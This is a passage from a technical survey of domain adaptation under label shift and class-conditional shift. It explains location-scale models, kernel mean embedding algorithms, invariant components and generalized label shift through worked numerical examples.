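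This benefit depends on w(y) being diagonal. *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023) drops that requirement and allows any invertible matrix for each class. A general matrix can turn any normal distribution into any other, unless one of them is confined to fewer dimensions, so correlations no longer distinguish normal classes and these classes become interchangeable again. The paper can allow such matrices because it assumes some labelled target cases are available. It derives the formula that determines the smallest variance an estimate of a classifier's target error can have, and leaves a fuller study of this type of shift to future work.

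Astronomers have used a similar relaxation without target labels. In *Automatic Survey-Invariant Classification of Variable Stars*, Benavente, Protopapas and Pichara (2018) adapt classifiers trained on one sky survey to another, whose telescope might have different filters, sensitivity or observing times. They model each survey's features as a mixture of normal distributions, and translate, rotate and scale each component of one mixture to obtain a component of the other. They then apply these transformations to the labelled stars, weighting each one by how well its component accounts for the star. The transformed stars can be used to train any classifier.

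This model is more flexible than a single change per class, because a class can have several parts that move separately. But allowing rotation loses much of the information that correlations would supply. The transformations come from unlabelled data in both surveys, and Benavente and colleagues explicitly assume that whatever corrects the unlabelled data will also correct the labelled data. This assumption can fail, as in the two-normal example, where both explanations correct the unlabelled data perfectly.

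### When a class changes its shape

In the cases so far, the location-scale assumption held, and the difficulty was choosing among several explanations that fit the data. If the assumption is false, an explanation can be the only one that fits perfectly and still be badly wrong.

Suppose the source hospital has equal numbers of healthy and ill patients. Healthy patients' scores follow N(0, 1). Among the ill, 60% have a mild form of the disease with scores that follow N(4, 1), and 40% have a severe form with scores that follow N(8, 1). At the target hospital, 30% of patients are ill and all of them have the mild form, perhaps because the severe cases go to a specialist centre. The scores there follow

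0.7 N(0, 1) + 0.3 N(4, 1)

The ill have lost one of their two peaks, and no location-scale change can remove a peak. But the analyst can still match the target exactly by leaving the healthy where they are and moving all the ill down by 4, which puts the mild cases at 0 and the severe cases at 4. With a prevalence of 75%, the severe cases make up 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 of all patients, and the mild and healthy together make up 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.7. If multipliers must be positive, this is the only exact fit.

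The estimated prevalence is 75%, but the true prevalence is 30%. The explanation also implies that 64% of patients with a score near zero are ill, so the analyst diagnoses everyone as ill and is wrong about 70% of patients. The original source classifier would have been wrong about 2%. The more flexible location-scale assumption predicts far worse than label shift here, even though it fits the data better. Label shift does not hold either, but the analyst would notice, because the target scores have a peak at 4 and none at 8, which no mixture of the source classes can produce.

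The mix of subtypes within a class can easily differ between clinics that see different stages of a disease, or between surveys that reach different kinds of star. The requirement is also harder to meet with more features, because all of them must satisfy it together. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (2016) criticizes the 2013 method for assuming that every feature transfers by a location-scale change, and looks for components of the features that transfer better.

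### One change for the whole domain

A simpler model applies the same change to all classes, as a miscalibrated sensor might. The simplest correction is to recentre the data, which means moving the decision threshold by the difference between the target mean and the source mean. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, analyse this for two normal classes with means −μ and μ and the same variance σ². The classes are equally common in the source, so the best threshold there is zero.

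Suppose μ = 2, σ = 1 and the target mean is 1. If both classes have moved up by 1, recentring reduces the error from 8.0% to 2.3%. But the target mean is also 1 if neither class has moved and the upper class now makes up 75% of cases. Recentring then raises the error from 2.3% to 11.9%, because it moves the threshold up to 1. The threshold should instead go down to −0.27, since the upper class has become more common. Jhawar and Wang prove that recentring always moves the threshold in the wrong direction when only the class priors have changed.

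An analyst who looks beyond the mean can distinguish these two targets, because their variances are 5 and 4. This is why the theorem asks a candidate to reproduce the whole feature distribution. Small samples limit what is possible even so. If the classes really have moved together, recentring on n target cases helps only when the movement exceeds roughly

√(μ² + σ²) / √n

or 0.22 for 100 cases in this example. Below that, the error in the estimated mean costs more than the correction gains.

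*SPDIM* (Li, Kawanabe and Kobler, 2024) describes the same weakness in methods for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Some leading methods use the geometry of covariance matrices to align the statistics of recordings from different days or people. These methods can compensate for certain conditional shifts, but they do harm when the class priors also change, as they do in sleep-stage classification. The proposed remedy learns one further parameter for each target domain by information maximization, which rewards predictions that are confident for each case but varied overall. In simulations, this compensated for the shifts that the paper's model allows.

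Vega and Greiner, whose method assumes constant class priors, allow the classes to share any affine map, which is a much larger family of changes. Sharing one map prevents the classes from moving independently, but they can still swap places. In the two-normal example, replacing x with 5 − x moves class 0 from 0 to 5 and class 1 from 4 to 1. Requiring a positive multiplier would rule this out with one feature, but with several features a 180-degree rotation can have the same effect. Known priors help if they are unequal, because the larger class must then match the larger part of the target, but class size can't be used this way when the priors can change.

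Their experiments covered all 45 pairs of handwritten digits, using images from the standard MNIST collection as the source and images from the American postal service's USPS collection as the target. Without target labels, the method greatly improved accuracy on some pairs and reduced it on others, sometimes because it had aligned one digit with the other. Performance was also much worse when the common space had 13 dimensions instead of 5, which Vega and Greiner attribute to the difficulty of comparing distributions in many dimensions with limited data.

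Labels for 10% of the target images made a large difference. With these labels, accuracy in the 13-dimensional version rose on 12 digit pairs, stayed the same on 31 and fell on 2, by 2 and 5 percentage points. The largest gain, from 48% to 94%, was in telling 8 from 9. Every gain of 20 points or more involved the digit 9, so the experiment supports the method mainly where the original classifier handled one particular digit badly.

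### What a few target labels add

Choosing between the correct and the swapped explanation takes very little labelled data. In the two-normal example, the two explanations give opposite predictions for every case, and the correct one is right 98% of the time, so labelling one randomly chosen target case identifies the correct explanation with 98% probability. This is far fewer than the thousands of labels needed without any assumption about the shift, because the source already supplies the shape of each class.

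In *Flexible Transfer Learning under Support and Model Shift* (2014), Wang and Schneider use a few target labels to fit a wider family of changes. They predict grapevine yield, a continuous quantity, from photographs and apply location-scale changes to both the features and the labels. The shift and scale can vary across the feature space but must do so smoothly.

The method shifts the labelled target features until they overlap enough with the source features. A Gaussian process, a model that fits smooth curves, is trained on the source data and predicts a value for each shifted point. The method also rescales and shifts the observed target labels, adjusting all the constants together until the labels agree with the predictions. To predict the label of a new target case, it shifts the features, applies the source model, and then undoes the label rescaling and shift. The fit has many local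 optima, so Wang and Schneider search for a good one by random sampling.

One experiment transferred a model between photographs of two grape varieties, with 128 images of one and 96 of the other. With five target labels, the root-mean-square error was 1,197, compared with 1,479 for a model trained only on those labels and 2,330 for the 2013 method. The advantage was statistically significant with 5 and 10 labels. With 30 labels, the error was 960, slightly higher than the 937 for the model trained only on target labels.

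The comparison with the 2013 method is uneven because that method uses no target labels. It also assumes that the target labels stay within the range of the source labels. In a synthetic test, Wang and Schneider raised all the target values by 2, which put many of them outside that range, and reweighting source labels cannot produce values that the source lacks. Standardizing the features beforehand increased the 2013 method's mean squared error from 1.97 on the original data to 3.51 after centring and 4.71 after both centring and scaling.

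Their results are therefore better evidence for the value of a few labels than for the best form of the change. Only half of their model applies to classification, since classes such as "ill" and "healthy" have no location or scale. The closest equivalent to changing the labels is to exchange them, and a single labelled case is usually enough to decide whether to do so.

### Recent alternatives to a fixed stretch and shift

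*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) replaces the location-scale change with a common density ratio. The target distribution of each class is its source distribution multiplied by a function h(x), which is unknown but the same for all classes. The paper proves that the target distribution and h are identifiable if three things hold:

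- multiplying any source class by any allowed h gives a proper probability distribution;
- the source class-conditional distributions are linearly independent;
- every class occurs in the target.

Linear independence here is much easier to satisfy than the condition in Theorem 3, because it involves only the source classes and not all their scaled and shifted versions. An analyst can examine it with labelled source data. For example, the classes N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) satisfy it.

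But a common density ratio does not include location-scale changes as a special case. If both of these classes move up by 1, the ratio of the new density to the old is e^(x − 0.5) for class 0 and e^(x − 4.5) for class 1. These ratios differ by a factor of about 55, so no single h describes this change. The newer assumption suits a domain where some feature values become more or less common by the same factor in every class, but not a device that adds a constant to every reading.

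With several labelled source domains, the analyst does not have to choose the form of the change in advance. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) assumes that a class's distributions in all domains, including the target, lie on a low-dimensional surface, so a few mixture weights describe the class in any one domain. The distributions must also vary enough with these weights for a change to be detectable in the unlabelled data. The paper proves that, under these and some further assumptions, the joint distribution of features and labels in the target is identifiable.

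## How do kernel embeddings turn the assumption into an algorithm?

To find the class priors and class-conditional distributions that Theorem 3 identifies, an algorithm has to use samples alone to measure how far each candidate's feature distribution is from the target's. Estimating and comparing the two densities works badly when there are many features. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* instead compares averages, and chooses what to average so that any difference between the distributions shows up in them.

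### Distributions as vectors

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster if the width σ is small. Every kernel of this type has a feature map ψ, which turns a point into a vector, often with infinitely many coordinates, so that k(x, x′) is the inner product of ψ(x) and ψ(x′). The kernel mean embedding of a distribution P is the average of these vectors:

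μ_P = E[ψ(X)], where X follows P

The distance between two embeddings is the maximum mean discrepancy. Nobody has to write out the vectors, because the squared distance needs only kernel values:

‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = E k(X, X′) − 2 E k(X, Z) + E k(Z, Z′)

Here X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Z and Z′ are independent draws from Q. In practice, averages over pairs of data points replace the expectations.

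The kernel determines what the embedding retains. With the linear kernel, which is the inner product of x and x′, the embedding is just the mean, so any two distributions with the same mean are at distance zero. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different embeddings. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so a distance of zero means the two distributions are the same.

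This is a condition on the kernel, so the analyst can meet it by choosing a suitable one. The location-scale assumption and the linear-independence condition are about the world, and no choice of kernel can make them true. For example, all four explanations of the hospital where half the patients show the sign are at distance zero from the target under every kernel.

### The conditional embedding operator

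The algorithm also needs a way to get from class priors to a feature distribution. Give the labels a feature map φ of their own and define

C_XY = E[ψ(X) φ(Y)ᵀ], C_YY = E[φ(Y) φ(Y)ᵀ], U = C_XY C_YY⁻¹

For classes, φ(y) can be a list with a 1 in position y and 0 elsewhere. C_YY is then a diagonal matrix of class priors, and column y of C_XY is P(y) times μ_y, the embedding of the features in class y. Multiplying by C_YY⁻¹ divides out the priors, so the columns of U are simply the class embeddings. The embedding of P(Y) is the list of priors, and therefore

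U μ_P(Y) = Σ_y P(y) μ_y = μ_P(X)

This is the mixture equation written as a linear equation between vectors. U depends only on P(X|Y), so an analyst can estimate it from source data and apply it to different priors. With a smoother feature map for the labels, the formula also covers continuous Y.

### The procedure

The algorithm looks for class weights β(y), multipliers w(y) and offsets b(y) that minimize

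J = ‖ embedding of the moved and reweighted source − embedding of the target ‖²

It starts with the source classes where they are, then proceeds as follows.

1. **Weights.** With the multipliers and offsets fixed, J is a convex quadratic function of the class weights, so quadratic programming finds the minimum reliably. Each weight must lie between 0 and a chosen maximum, and the average weight over the source examples must be within a small tolerance of 1.
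2. **Moves.** With the weights fixed, a conjugate-gradient search adjusts the multipliers and offsets to reduce J plus the squared penalty on multipliers far from 1 and offsets far from 0.
3. **Alternation.** The algorithm repeats these two steps until the values settle.
4. **Training.** Each source example x with label y becomes w(y)x + b(y), keeps its label and gets weight β(y). Any classifier that accepts weighted examples can train on the result and then apply directly to the raw target features.

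The maximum weight stops a few source examples from dominating training, but it also limits the priors the method can find. If the maximum is 10 and a class makes up 1% of the source, the method cannot estimate that class at more than 10% of the target.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* simplifies the objective by dropping the conditional operator. The embedding of the reweighted source is just a weighted average over labelled source pairs:

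Σ_y β(y) P_S(y) μ_y = E_S[β(Y) ψ(X)]

This is simpler and also removes a distortion. Estimating U usually involves adding a small constant λ to stabilize the matrix inverse. With the 0-and-1 label map, this multiplies the contribution of a class with source share s by s/(s + λ). If λ is 0.01, a class that makes up 95% of the source keeps 99% of its contribution, but a class that makes up 5% keeps only 83%. The quadratic programme then tends to offset this shrinkage by overestimating the rare class's weight.

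The two normal classes from the location-scale example illustrate the alternation. The source classes are N(0, 1) and N(4, 1), and the target is 0.7 N(1, 1) + 0.3 N(5, 1). With unlimited data and a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the first quadratic programme puts the prior of class 1 at 0.40. If we keep the multipliers at 1 and leave out the penalty, the best offsets for that prior place both classes within about 0.15 of their true positions. The next quadratic programme gives a prior of 0.30, correct to two decimals.

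The penalty makes the offsets somewhat too small, especially for the rare class, whose small weight means that misplacing it adds little to J. A weak penalty therefore gives better offsets in this example, but the algorithm still needs some penalty to favour solutions that keep the classes in order.

The moves step is not convex, so it can also stop at a local optimum. With a narrow kernel, a source class that starts far from its place in the target has almost no similarity to the points there, and the gradient is too small to move it. A wider kernel works over longer distances but blurs the details of shape that distinguish the classes. Starting the search from several positions helps.

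### The estimated prior is a projection

With two classes and no moves, the quadratic programme has a solution that fits on one line. It chooses the prior p of class 1 to minimize

‖ μ_T − μ_0 − p(μ_1 − μ_0) ‖²

where μ_T is the embedding of the target and μ_0 and μ_1 are those of the source classes. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p = ⟨μ_T − μ_0, μ_1 − μ_0⟩ / ‖μ_1 − μ_0‖²

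with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Geometrically, the algorithm projects the target onto the line through the two class embeddings and reads off how far along it lies. This is also the estimator of Vaz and colleagues, with the inner product of ψ(x) and μ_1 − μ_0 as the numerical summary g(x).

The projection formula shows which unmodelled changes bias the estimated prior. Suppose the kernel is linear, there are two features, the source class means are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the true target prior of the second class is 0.3. If neither class moves, the target mean is (1.2, 0) and the estimate is 1.2/4 = 0.3. If both classes move by (1, 0), the target mean becomes (2.2, 0) and the estimate rises to 0.55. The fit is still perfect, so it doesn't reveal the error. If both classes move by (0, 1) instead, the target mean is (1.2, 1). The estimate stays at 0.3, and the target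 mean lies a distance of 1 from the line through the source class means, which reveals the change.

The (1, 0) case also shows why the full algorithm needs a characteristic kernel. With a linear kernel, a prior of 0.55 and no movement already give J = 0, so the moves step has nothing left to improve. A Gaussian kernel does register that the shapes differ, but how clearly depends on its width. This table gives the first estimate for the two normal classes, before any moves, when the true prior is 0.3:

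| Kernel width σ | Distance between the class embeddings | Estimated prior | Distance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 1.6 | 1.11 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.006 |

At a width of 10 the kernel behaves almost like the linear one. The sampling error in the embedding of 1,000 target cases is also about 0.006, so the misfit would be indistinguishable from sampling noise. At a width of 1 the sampling error is about 0.026, and the misfit is ten times as large.

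The projection works even when the source labels are incomplete. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) covers a source with some confirmed patients and an unlabelled sample of the whole population, but no confirmed healthy people. If the source prior π is known, the embedding of the healthy can be calculated by subtraction from the embeddings of the population and the confirmed patients, and the target prior again has an explicit formula. The error bound is proportional to 1/(1 − π), so the method is less reliable when few people in the source are healthy. The method assumes label shift, and estimating π usually requires a further assumption.

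### Sample size, kernel width and cost

Iyer, Nath and Sarawagi (2014), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Class Ratio Estimation*, proved that under label shift the priors estimated in the weights step converge to the true ones. The squared error falls at least as fast as 1/n when all the sample sizes grow together. For two classes, their bound is small when the class embeddings are far apart compared with the spread of the data.

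Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023), in *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching*, tightened this result. With n source and m target cases and a bounded kernel, their bound on the error in the priors is, up to constants and logarithms,

(1/√Δ) · (‖w‖/√n + 1/√m)

where w is now the list of true class weights. Δ measures how easily the kernel tells any one class from a mixture of the others, and for two classes it is half the squared distance between their embeddings. The term in m is smaller than in the earlier bound by a factor of the number of classes. A rare source class also does less harm, provided it is rare in the target too.

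The bounds are more useful for showing which factors affect the error than for predicting its size. Suppose there are two normally distributed classes that don't shift between source and target, with 500 source cases each and 1,000 target cases in total. With a kernel of width 1, the 95% bound of Dussap and colleagues allows an error of about 0.76 in the estimated prior, while the estimator's standard error is about 0.02.

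Since the kernel enters their bound mainly through Δ, Dussap and colleagues choose the width that makes Δ largest, which is about 1.6 in the table. This reduces sampling error under label shift, but the error from an unmodelled move is larger at 1.6 than at 1. Iyer and colleagues instead learn a combination of several kernels. They resample the labelled source data to create practice sets with known priors, and favour kernels that recover those priors. They report errors up to 60% lower than the best existing method's. But the practice sets all have the source's P(X|Y), so they can't be used to learn which kernel works best when P(X|Y) changes.

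More classes make the problem harder. Δ depends on the class that is hardest to distinguish from a mixture of the others, and a larger set of classes is more likely to include one that is hard to distinguish. With 60 classes and 20 features, the moves step also has to estimate 2,400 constants, and the data constrain those of the rarest classes least.

Computing the kernel for every pair takes on the order of n(n + m) operations, or 200 million kernel values for 10,000 cases from each domain. Estimating the weights alone requires computing these values only once, but the full algorithm moves the source points, so it has to recalculate them as the search proceeds. Random Fourier features reduce this to the order of D(n + m) operations by approximating the Gaussian kernel with D explicit coordinates. Using this approximation on two datasets of five million points and five features, Dussap and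 colleagues estimated the priors in under a second, compared with almost two minutes for the exact kernel.

Lipton and colleagues use a confusion matrix instead of a kernel, and list as an advantage that their method's accuracy does not depend on the number of features. *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (2023) makes the related criticism that matching whole feature distributions is a roundabout way to find the unknowns under label shift, which are just a few class probabilities.

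Dussap and colleagues show that the confusion-matrix estimate comes from the same matching problem, with the classifier's predicted class as the feature map and negative priors allowed. This leaves few dimensions to estimate, but it removes the directions in which an unmodelled change could occur without affecting the estimated priors, as the (0, 1) move did.

### When part of the target fits no class

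Dussap and colleagues also analyse what happens when the label shift assumption fails. Changes along the span of the source class embeddings then cause an error in the estimated priors that persists however much data there is. The effect of changes orthogonal to that span disappears as the samples grow.

They apply this to a target that contains some cases from an unknown extra class. Their "soft" estimator lets the class shares add up to less than 1, so it can leave some of the target unassigned. A Gaussian kernel makes the embeddings of distant groups of points nearly orthogonal, so the soft estimator should ignore an extra class that lies far from the others.

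Suppose the two normal classes stay centered at 0 and 4 with a 70:30 split, but 20% of all target cases come from N(20, 1). With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the soft estimator assigns 56% of cases to class 0 and 24% to class 1, which preserves the split. Requiring the shares to add up to 100% spreads the extra cases evenly over both classes and raises the estimate for class 1 to 34%. With a linear kernel, the estimate for class 1 is 100%, because the distant cases move the mean beyond both classes. If the extra class is centered at 2, between the other two, even the soft estimator assigns its cases to them, and class 1 makes up 34% of the assigned cases.

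Their experiments follow the same pattern. In simulations with five normal classes and up to 30% contamination, the soft Gaussian method did best when the contamination was scattered background noise or a distant extra class, but lost its advantage when the extra class lay among the others. They also tested the methods on blood-cell measurements from seven laboratories, sorted by hand into 10 cell types, removing one type at a time from the source. The soft Gaussian method was again the most robust, especially when the missing type was common.

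Source and target always came from the same laboratory in this test because samples can vary greatly between laboratories. Label shift is therefore a reasonable assumption for the remaining cell types, but the test leaves out the change in P(X|Y) that generalized target shift addresses.

Maximum-likelihood estimates have a guarantee against any kind of contamination. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves that with k classes, n target cases and a contaminated share λ₀, the squared error is at most a constant times

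λ₀ + (k log(n/k) + ξ)/n

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ), if the source class-conditional distributions are known. The constant depends on how well separated the classes are, but the bound is the same wherever the extra cases lie. Lecestre points out that the guarantee of Dussap and colleagues covers only a specific type of contamination.

The trade-off is a weaker guarantee in the favourable cases. In the example with 20% of cases at 20, maximum likelihood counts them all as class 1 and estimates a prior of about 0.44, whereas the soft Gaussian method estimates 0.30. The bound also stays close to its value for clean data only if λ₀ is small compared with k log(n/k)/n. With two classes and 10,000 cases, well under 17 cases can be contaminated.

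*Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) instead allows whole source domains to be arbitrarily corrupted, up to a certain share of them, and assumes label shift holds for the rest.

All these guarantees are meant for targets in which most cases still resemble their source class. A new device may instead move the features of every case. If both normal classes moved so far that they no longer resembled either source class, the Gaussian projection would return a prior of 0.5 regardless of the true prior, and the soft version would leave nearly every case unassigned. Estimating the moves along with the weights can correct this if the location-scale assumption holds and the search finds the right solution.

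## Is it enough that some features or a learned representation stay stable within each class?

The analyst can assume only that some features, or some function of the features, have the same distribution within each class in both domains, instead of requiring every feature to follow a location-scale change. They can then use these stable features or this function to estimate the target priors and train a classifier.

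At the hospital with the new device, the prevalence is 30% and the sign appears in 90% of the ill and 40% of the healthy. Suppose both hospitals also run a blood test that is positive for 70% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. Then 28% of target patients test positive, and solving 0.7π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.28 for the prevalence π gives the correct 30%. Diagnosing patients as ill exactly when their blood test is positive misclassifies 16% of them. An analyst who knew the new device's rates could also use the sign and reduce this error to 14%, if the sign and the blood test are independent within each class. Ignoring the sign therefore adds only about two percentage points of error here.

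But the analyst has to know which test is stable, and finding the stable part is most of the difficulty with this approach. Assuming that the sign is stable gives a prevalence of 58%, and this explanation can also fit the target data exactly, including how often both tests are positive.

### Projections that stay stable

In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues look for the stable part among linear combinations of the features. A matrix W with perpendicular columns of length 1 turns the D original features into d new ones, WᵀX. These are conditional invariant components if

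P_S(WᵀX | Y) = P_T(WᵀX | Y)

Without target labels, nobody can compare the two sides directly. The method instead looks for a projection W and class weights β that minimize

J = ‖ E_S[β(Y) ψ(WᵀX)] − E_T[ψ(WᵀX)] ‖²

This is the kernel objective of the previous section, with a projection in place of the class-specific moves.

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfect match (J = 0) gives the correct target priors and truly invariant components under two conditions. First, the projected source classes must be linearly independent, which rules out projections that make two classes look alike. Second, each class's source and target distributions of WᵀX must satisfy the linear-independence condition from the location-scale theorem. A yes-or-no feature violates the second condition whenever either of its rates has changed, which is why the sign could be mistaken for the stable test at the hospital.

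Their toy case shows what the class weights contribute. There are two classes and two features, and the prior of class 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Feature X₁ keeps its distribution in both classes. Feature X₂ keeps it only in class 2, while its mean in class 1 moves from 3 to 4. The table gives the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the domains, and each method prefers the feature with the lower value:

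| Feature | Source unweighted | Source reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, stable in both classes | 0.0772 | 0.000225 |
| X₂, changed in class 1 | 0.0238 | 0.0644 |

The unweighted column comes from domain invariant projection, a 2013 method that looks for projections with the same overall distribution in both domains. It picks the wrong feature, X₂. If a stable feature distinguishes the classes, its overall distribution must change when the priors change, so unweighted matching penalizes X₁ for distinguishing the classes. For X₂, the change in priors and the change within classes can partly offset each other. If class 2 has the higher values, making class 1 more common lowers the average, while shifting class 1's values upward raises it.

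If the kernel is the same, the reweighted figure for X₂ can't come from the weights that best fit X₂ alone, because weights of 1 would already give 0.0238. Presumably it uses weights fitted to X₁ or to both features. The example therefore shows that the right weights reveal the change in X₂, but not what happens if an algorithm can pick separate weights for each candidate feature.

If the priors do not change, the method reduces to domain invariant projection. This gives the older method a justification it had lacked, since it was originally motivated by covariate shift. In simulations, domain invariant projection did slightly better than the reweighted version when the priors barely changed, because estimating the weights adds random error.

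A stable projection can also be useless. A feature that is pure noise, with one distribution for every class and domain, makes J zero. To avoid this, Gong and colleagues add a term that measures how much of the variation in the source labels the components leave unexplained:

ε · trace[ L (K + nεI)⁻¹ ]

Here L holds the kernel values between source labels, K holds those between the source components, n is the number of source cases, and ε is a small constant, set to 0.01. The term is small if cases with similar components have similar labels. In their experiments on real data, the method performed about equally well with and without this term.

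Some problems may have too few invariant components for accurate prediction. Conditional transferable components meet a looser requirement, because their distribution within each class may differ between the domains by a location-scale change. To find them, the algorithm also estimates multipliers and offsets, as the 2013 method does, but only for the d components. It penalizes large changes in offsets one-tenth as heavily as large changes in multipliers, because Gong and colleagues found that locations usually change more than scales.

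The search alternates as before, with one more step to update the projection W. For the final projection, the estimated weights bring J within order 1/√n of the lowest value any weights could achieve. There is no such guarantee for the projection itself, because the problem is not convex in W.

### How errors in two classes can cancel

A small J means that the overall distributions nearly match. To see what this implies for each class, let μ_S,y and μ_T,y be the embeddings of WᵀX in class y, and define the error in that class as

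Δ_y = P_new(y) μ_S,y − P_T(y) μ_T,y

where P_new(y) is the estimated target prior. With two classes, J = ‖Δ₀ + Δ₁‖². Accurate prediction requires both errors to be small, so that the joint distribution of components and labels is right. With the 0-and-1 label map, the squared distance between the estimated and true joint distributions is ‖Δ₀‖² + ‖Δ₁‖².

If Δ₀ and Δ₁ are arrows pointing in roughly the same direction, their sum is long whenever either of them is. If they point in opposite directions, the sum can be short even though both are long. Gong and colleagues express this through the angle θ between them. The squared joint distance is at most

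- J, if θ is between 0 and 90 degrees;
- 2J / sin²θ, if θ is between 90 and 180 degrees.

The factor 2/sin²θ is 2.7 at 120 degrees, 8 at 150 and about 66 at 170. This is close to the true worst case, since two arrows of equal length at 170 degrees give a ratio of 65.8. The factor applies to squared distances, so at 170 degrees the unsquared factor is about 8. With 1,000 target cases and a Gaussian kernel, sampling error alone produces a mismatch of 0.026, so a joint distance of 0.21 could go undetected at that angle.

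When θ is 180 degrees, there is no bound. This happened with the two normal classes that could swap places, where the errors cancelled exactly. The analyst also cannot measure θ, because both errors depend on how the features are distributed within the target classes.

Gong and colleagues argue that cancellation is rare when the label causes the features, because the mechanisms that generate the two classes would have to change in a coordinated way and nothing in such a system coordinates them. This is reasonable for a projection chosen in advance, but the algorithm searches for the projection that makes J small. Since cancellation can make J small, the search may settle on a projection whose errors cancel, even if there are only a few. The risk grows with the number of functions the algorithm can try, which matters for neural networks.

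### Unweighted matching when the priors change

Domain-adversarial training uses a neural network g to compute a representation Z = g(X). A classifier predicts the label from Z, and a discriminator learns to tell source representations from target ones. Training adjusts g to keep the classifier accurate on the source while making the discriminator fail. If this succeeds completely, Z is domain-invariant, meaning that it has the same overall distribution in both domains.

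This goal conflicts with accuracy when the priors differ, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the conflict. Let class 1 make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target. If Z has the same distribution in both domains, so do the predictions, which means that the classifier assigns the same share q to class 1 in both. Its error rate in each domain is at least the gap between q and the true share. The two error rates therefore add up to at least

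|q − 0.5| + |q − 0.9| ≥ 0.4

A classifier that is wrong on 5% of source cases must be wrong on at least 35% of target cases, however much data it is trained on. With more than two classes, the minimum is half the sum of the absolute differences in the priors. If the representations match only approximately, this minimum falls by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

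*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a bound of this kind using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, D_JS, another measure of the difference between distributions. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extend it from two classes to any number:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ ( √D_JS(P_S(Y), P_T(Y)) − √D_JS(P_S(Z), P_T(Z)) )²

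Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the two domains, and the bound applies when the priors differ at least as much as the representations do. The lower bound rises as the representations match more closely. For priors of 0.5 and 0.9 and a perfect match, it is only about 0.05 with natural logarithms, so the elementary argument gives a much stronger bound.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also saw this harm in practice when they trained an ordinary adversarial network on handwritten digits with altered class frequencies. Its target accuracy fell after a few passes through the data. Classes that were over-represented in the target had collapsed onto under-represented ones, which must happen for the predicted class frequencies to match across domains.

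Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, show that combining the two kinds of matching does not resolve the conflict. If Z has the same distribution within each class in both domains, its overall distributions differ by

P_T(Z) − P_S(Z) = Σ_y (P_T(y) − P_S(y)) P(Z|y)

Suppose a representation has the same distribution within each class in both domains. If these class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, the representation's overall distribution is also the same in both domains only if the class priors are equal. When the priors differ, a representation can therefore be invariant overall or within each class, but not both, unless it loses information that separates the classes.

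They also prove that no representation can make the joint distribution of Z and Y the same in both domains when the priors differ. This follows because the joint distribution includes P(Y), which no function of the features can alter. A more informative result is that if a representation is invariant within classes and the classes do not overlap in it, some classifier is perfect in both domains. If the classes do overlap, every classifier makes errors in both domains, and the best decision in the overlap depends on the priors. Class weights therefore matter most for the final classifier when the classes are hard to separate.

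### Generalized label shift

Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose an assumption that avoids the conflict. A representation Z = g(X) satisfies generalized label shift if

P_S(Z | Y=y) = P_T(Z | Y=y) for every class y

Conditional invariant components are the special case in which g is a linear projection. If g leaves the features unchanged, the definition becomes ordinary label shift. Tachet des Combes and colleagues give the example of two collections of digit images that look different, but whose contours might look much the same when extracted separately in each collection. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* analyses the definition for general label spaces, including continuous labels.

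A constant representation, which maps every case to the same point, always satisfies generalized label shift but is useless for prediction. For the yes-or-no sign with the new device, no other representation satisfies it. An informative representation exists whenever one rule gives the correct label from the features for every case in both domains, because the output of that rule also satisfies the definition. Such a rule is plausible for many image tasks, so assuming that an informative representation exists may be quite safe, but the assumption gives little help in finding one.

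The theory of generalized label shift does explain what an analyst would gain from such a representation. Two quantities determine how much a classifier's error can change between domains. One is its error rate on the source class where it does worst, which the paper calls the balanced error rate and which is written B here. (The name usually refers to an average over classes.) The other is the conditional error gap G, the largest change between domains in the rate at which the classifier mistakes one given class for another. With k classes,

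|ε_S − ε_T| ≤ B · Σ_y |P_S(y) − P_T(y)| + 2(k − 1) G

Under generalized label shift, G is zero because the classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both domains. If the class priors are 0.5 and 0.9 and the worst-class error B is 5%, the target error differs from the source error by at most 0.8 × 5%, or 4 percentage points. With the same priors, a classifier that uses a domain-invariant representation and has a 5% source error would have a target error of at least 35%. The bound is not useful for the constant representation, because any classifier based on it gets some class entirely wrong, which makes B 100%.

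The bound weakens quickly if the assumption holds only approximately and there are many classes. With 65 classes, a conditional error gap of just 1% contributes 2 × 64 × 0.01 = 1.28, which is more than the largest possible difference between two error rates. Luo and Ren derive an alternative for a classifier trained on the reweighted source. If P_S^w denotes the source distribution after reweighting, the two error rates differ by at most

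2 [ TV(P_S^w(Y), P_T(Y)) + the average over classes of TV(P_S(Z|Y), P_T(Z|Y)) ]

where TV is the total variation distance. The average replaces the factor of k − 1, so the bound is tighter when there are many classes and most of the change is within them. It also separates the two tasks: the weights control the first distance and the representation controls the second.

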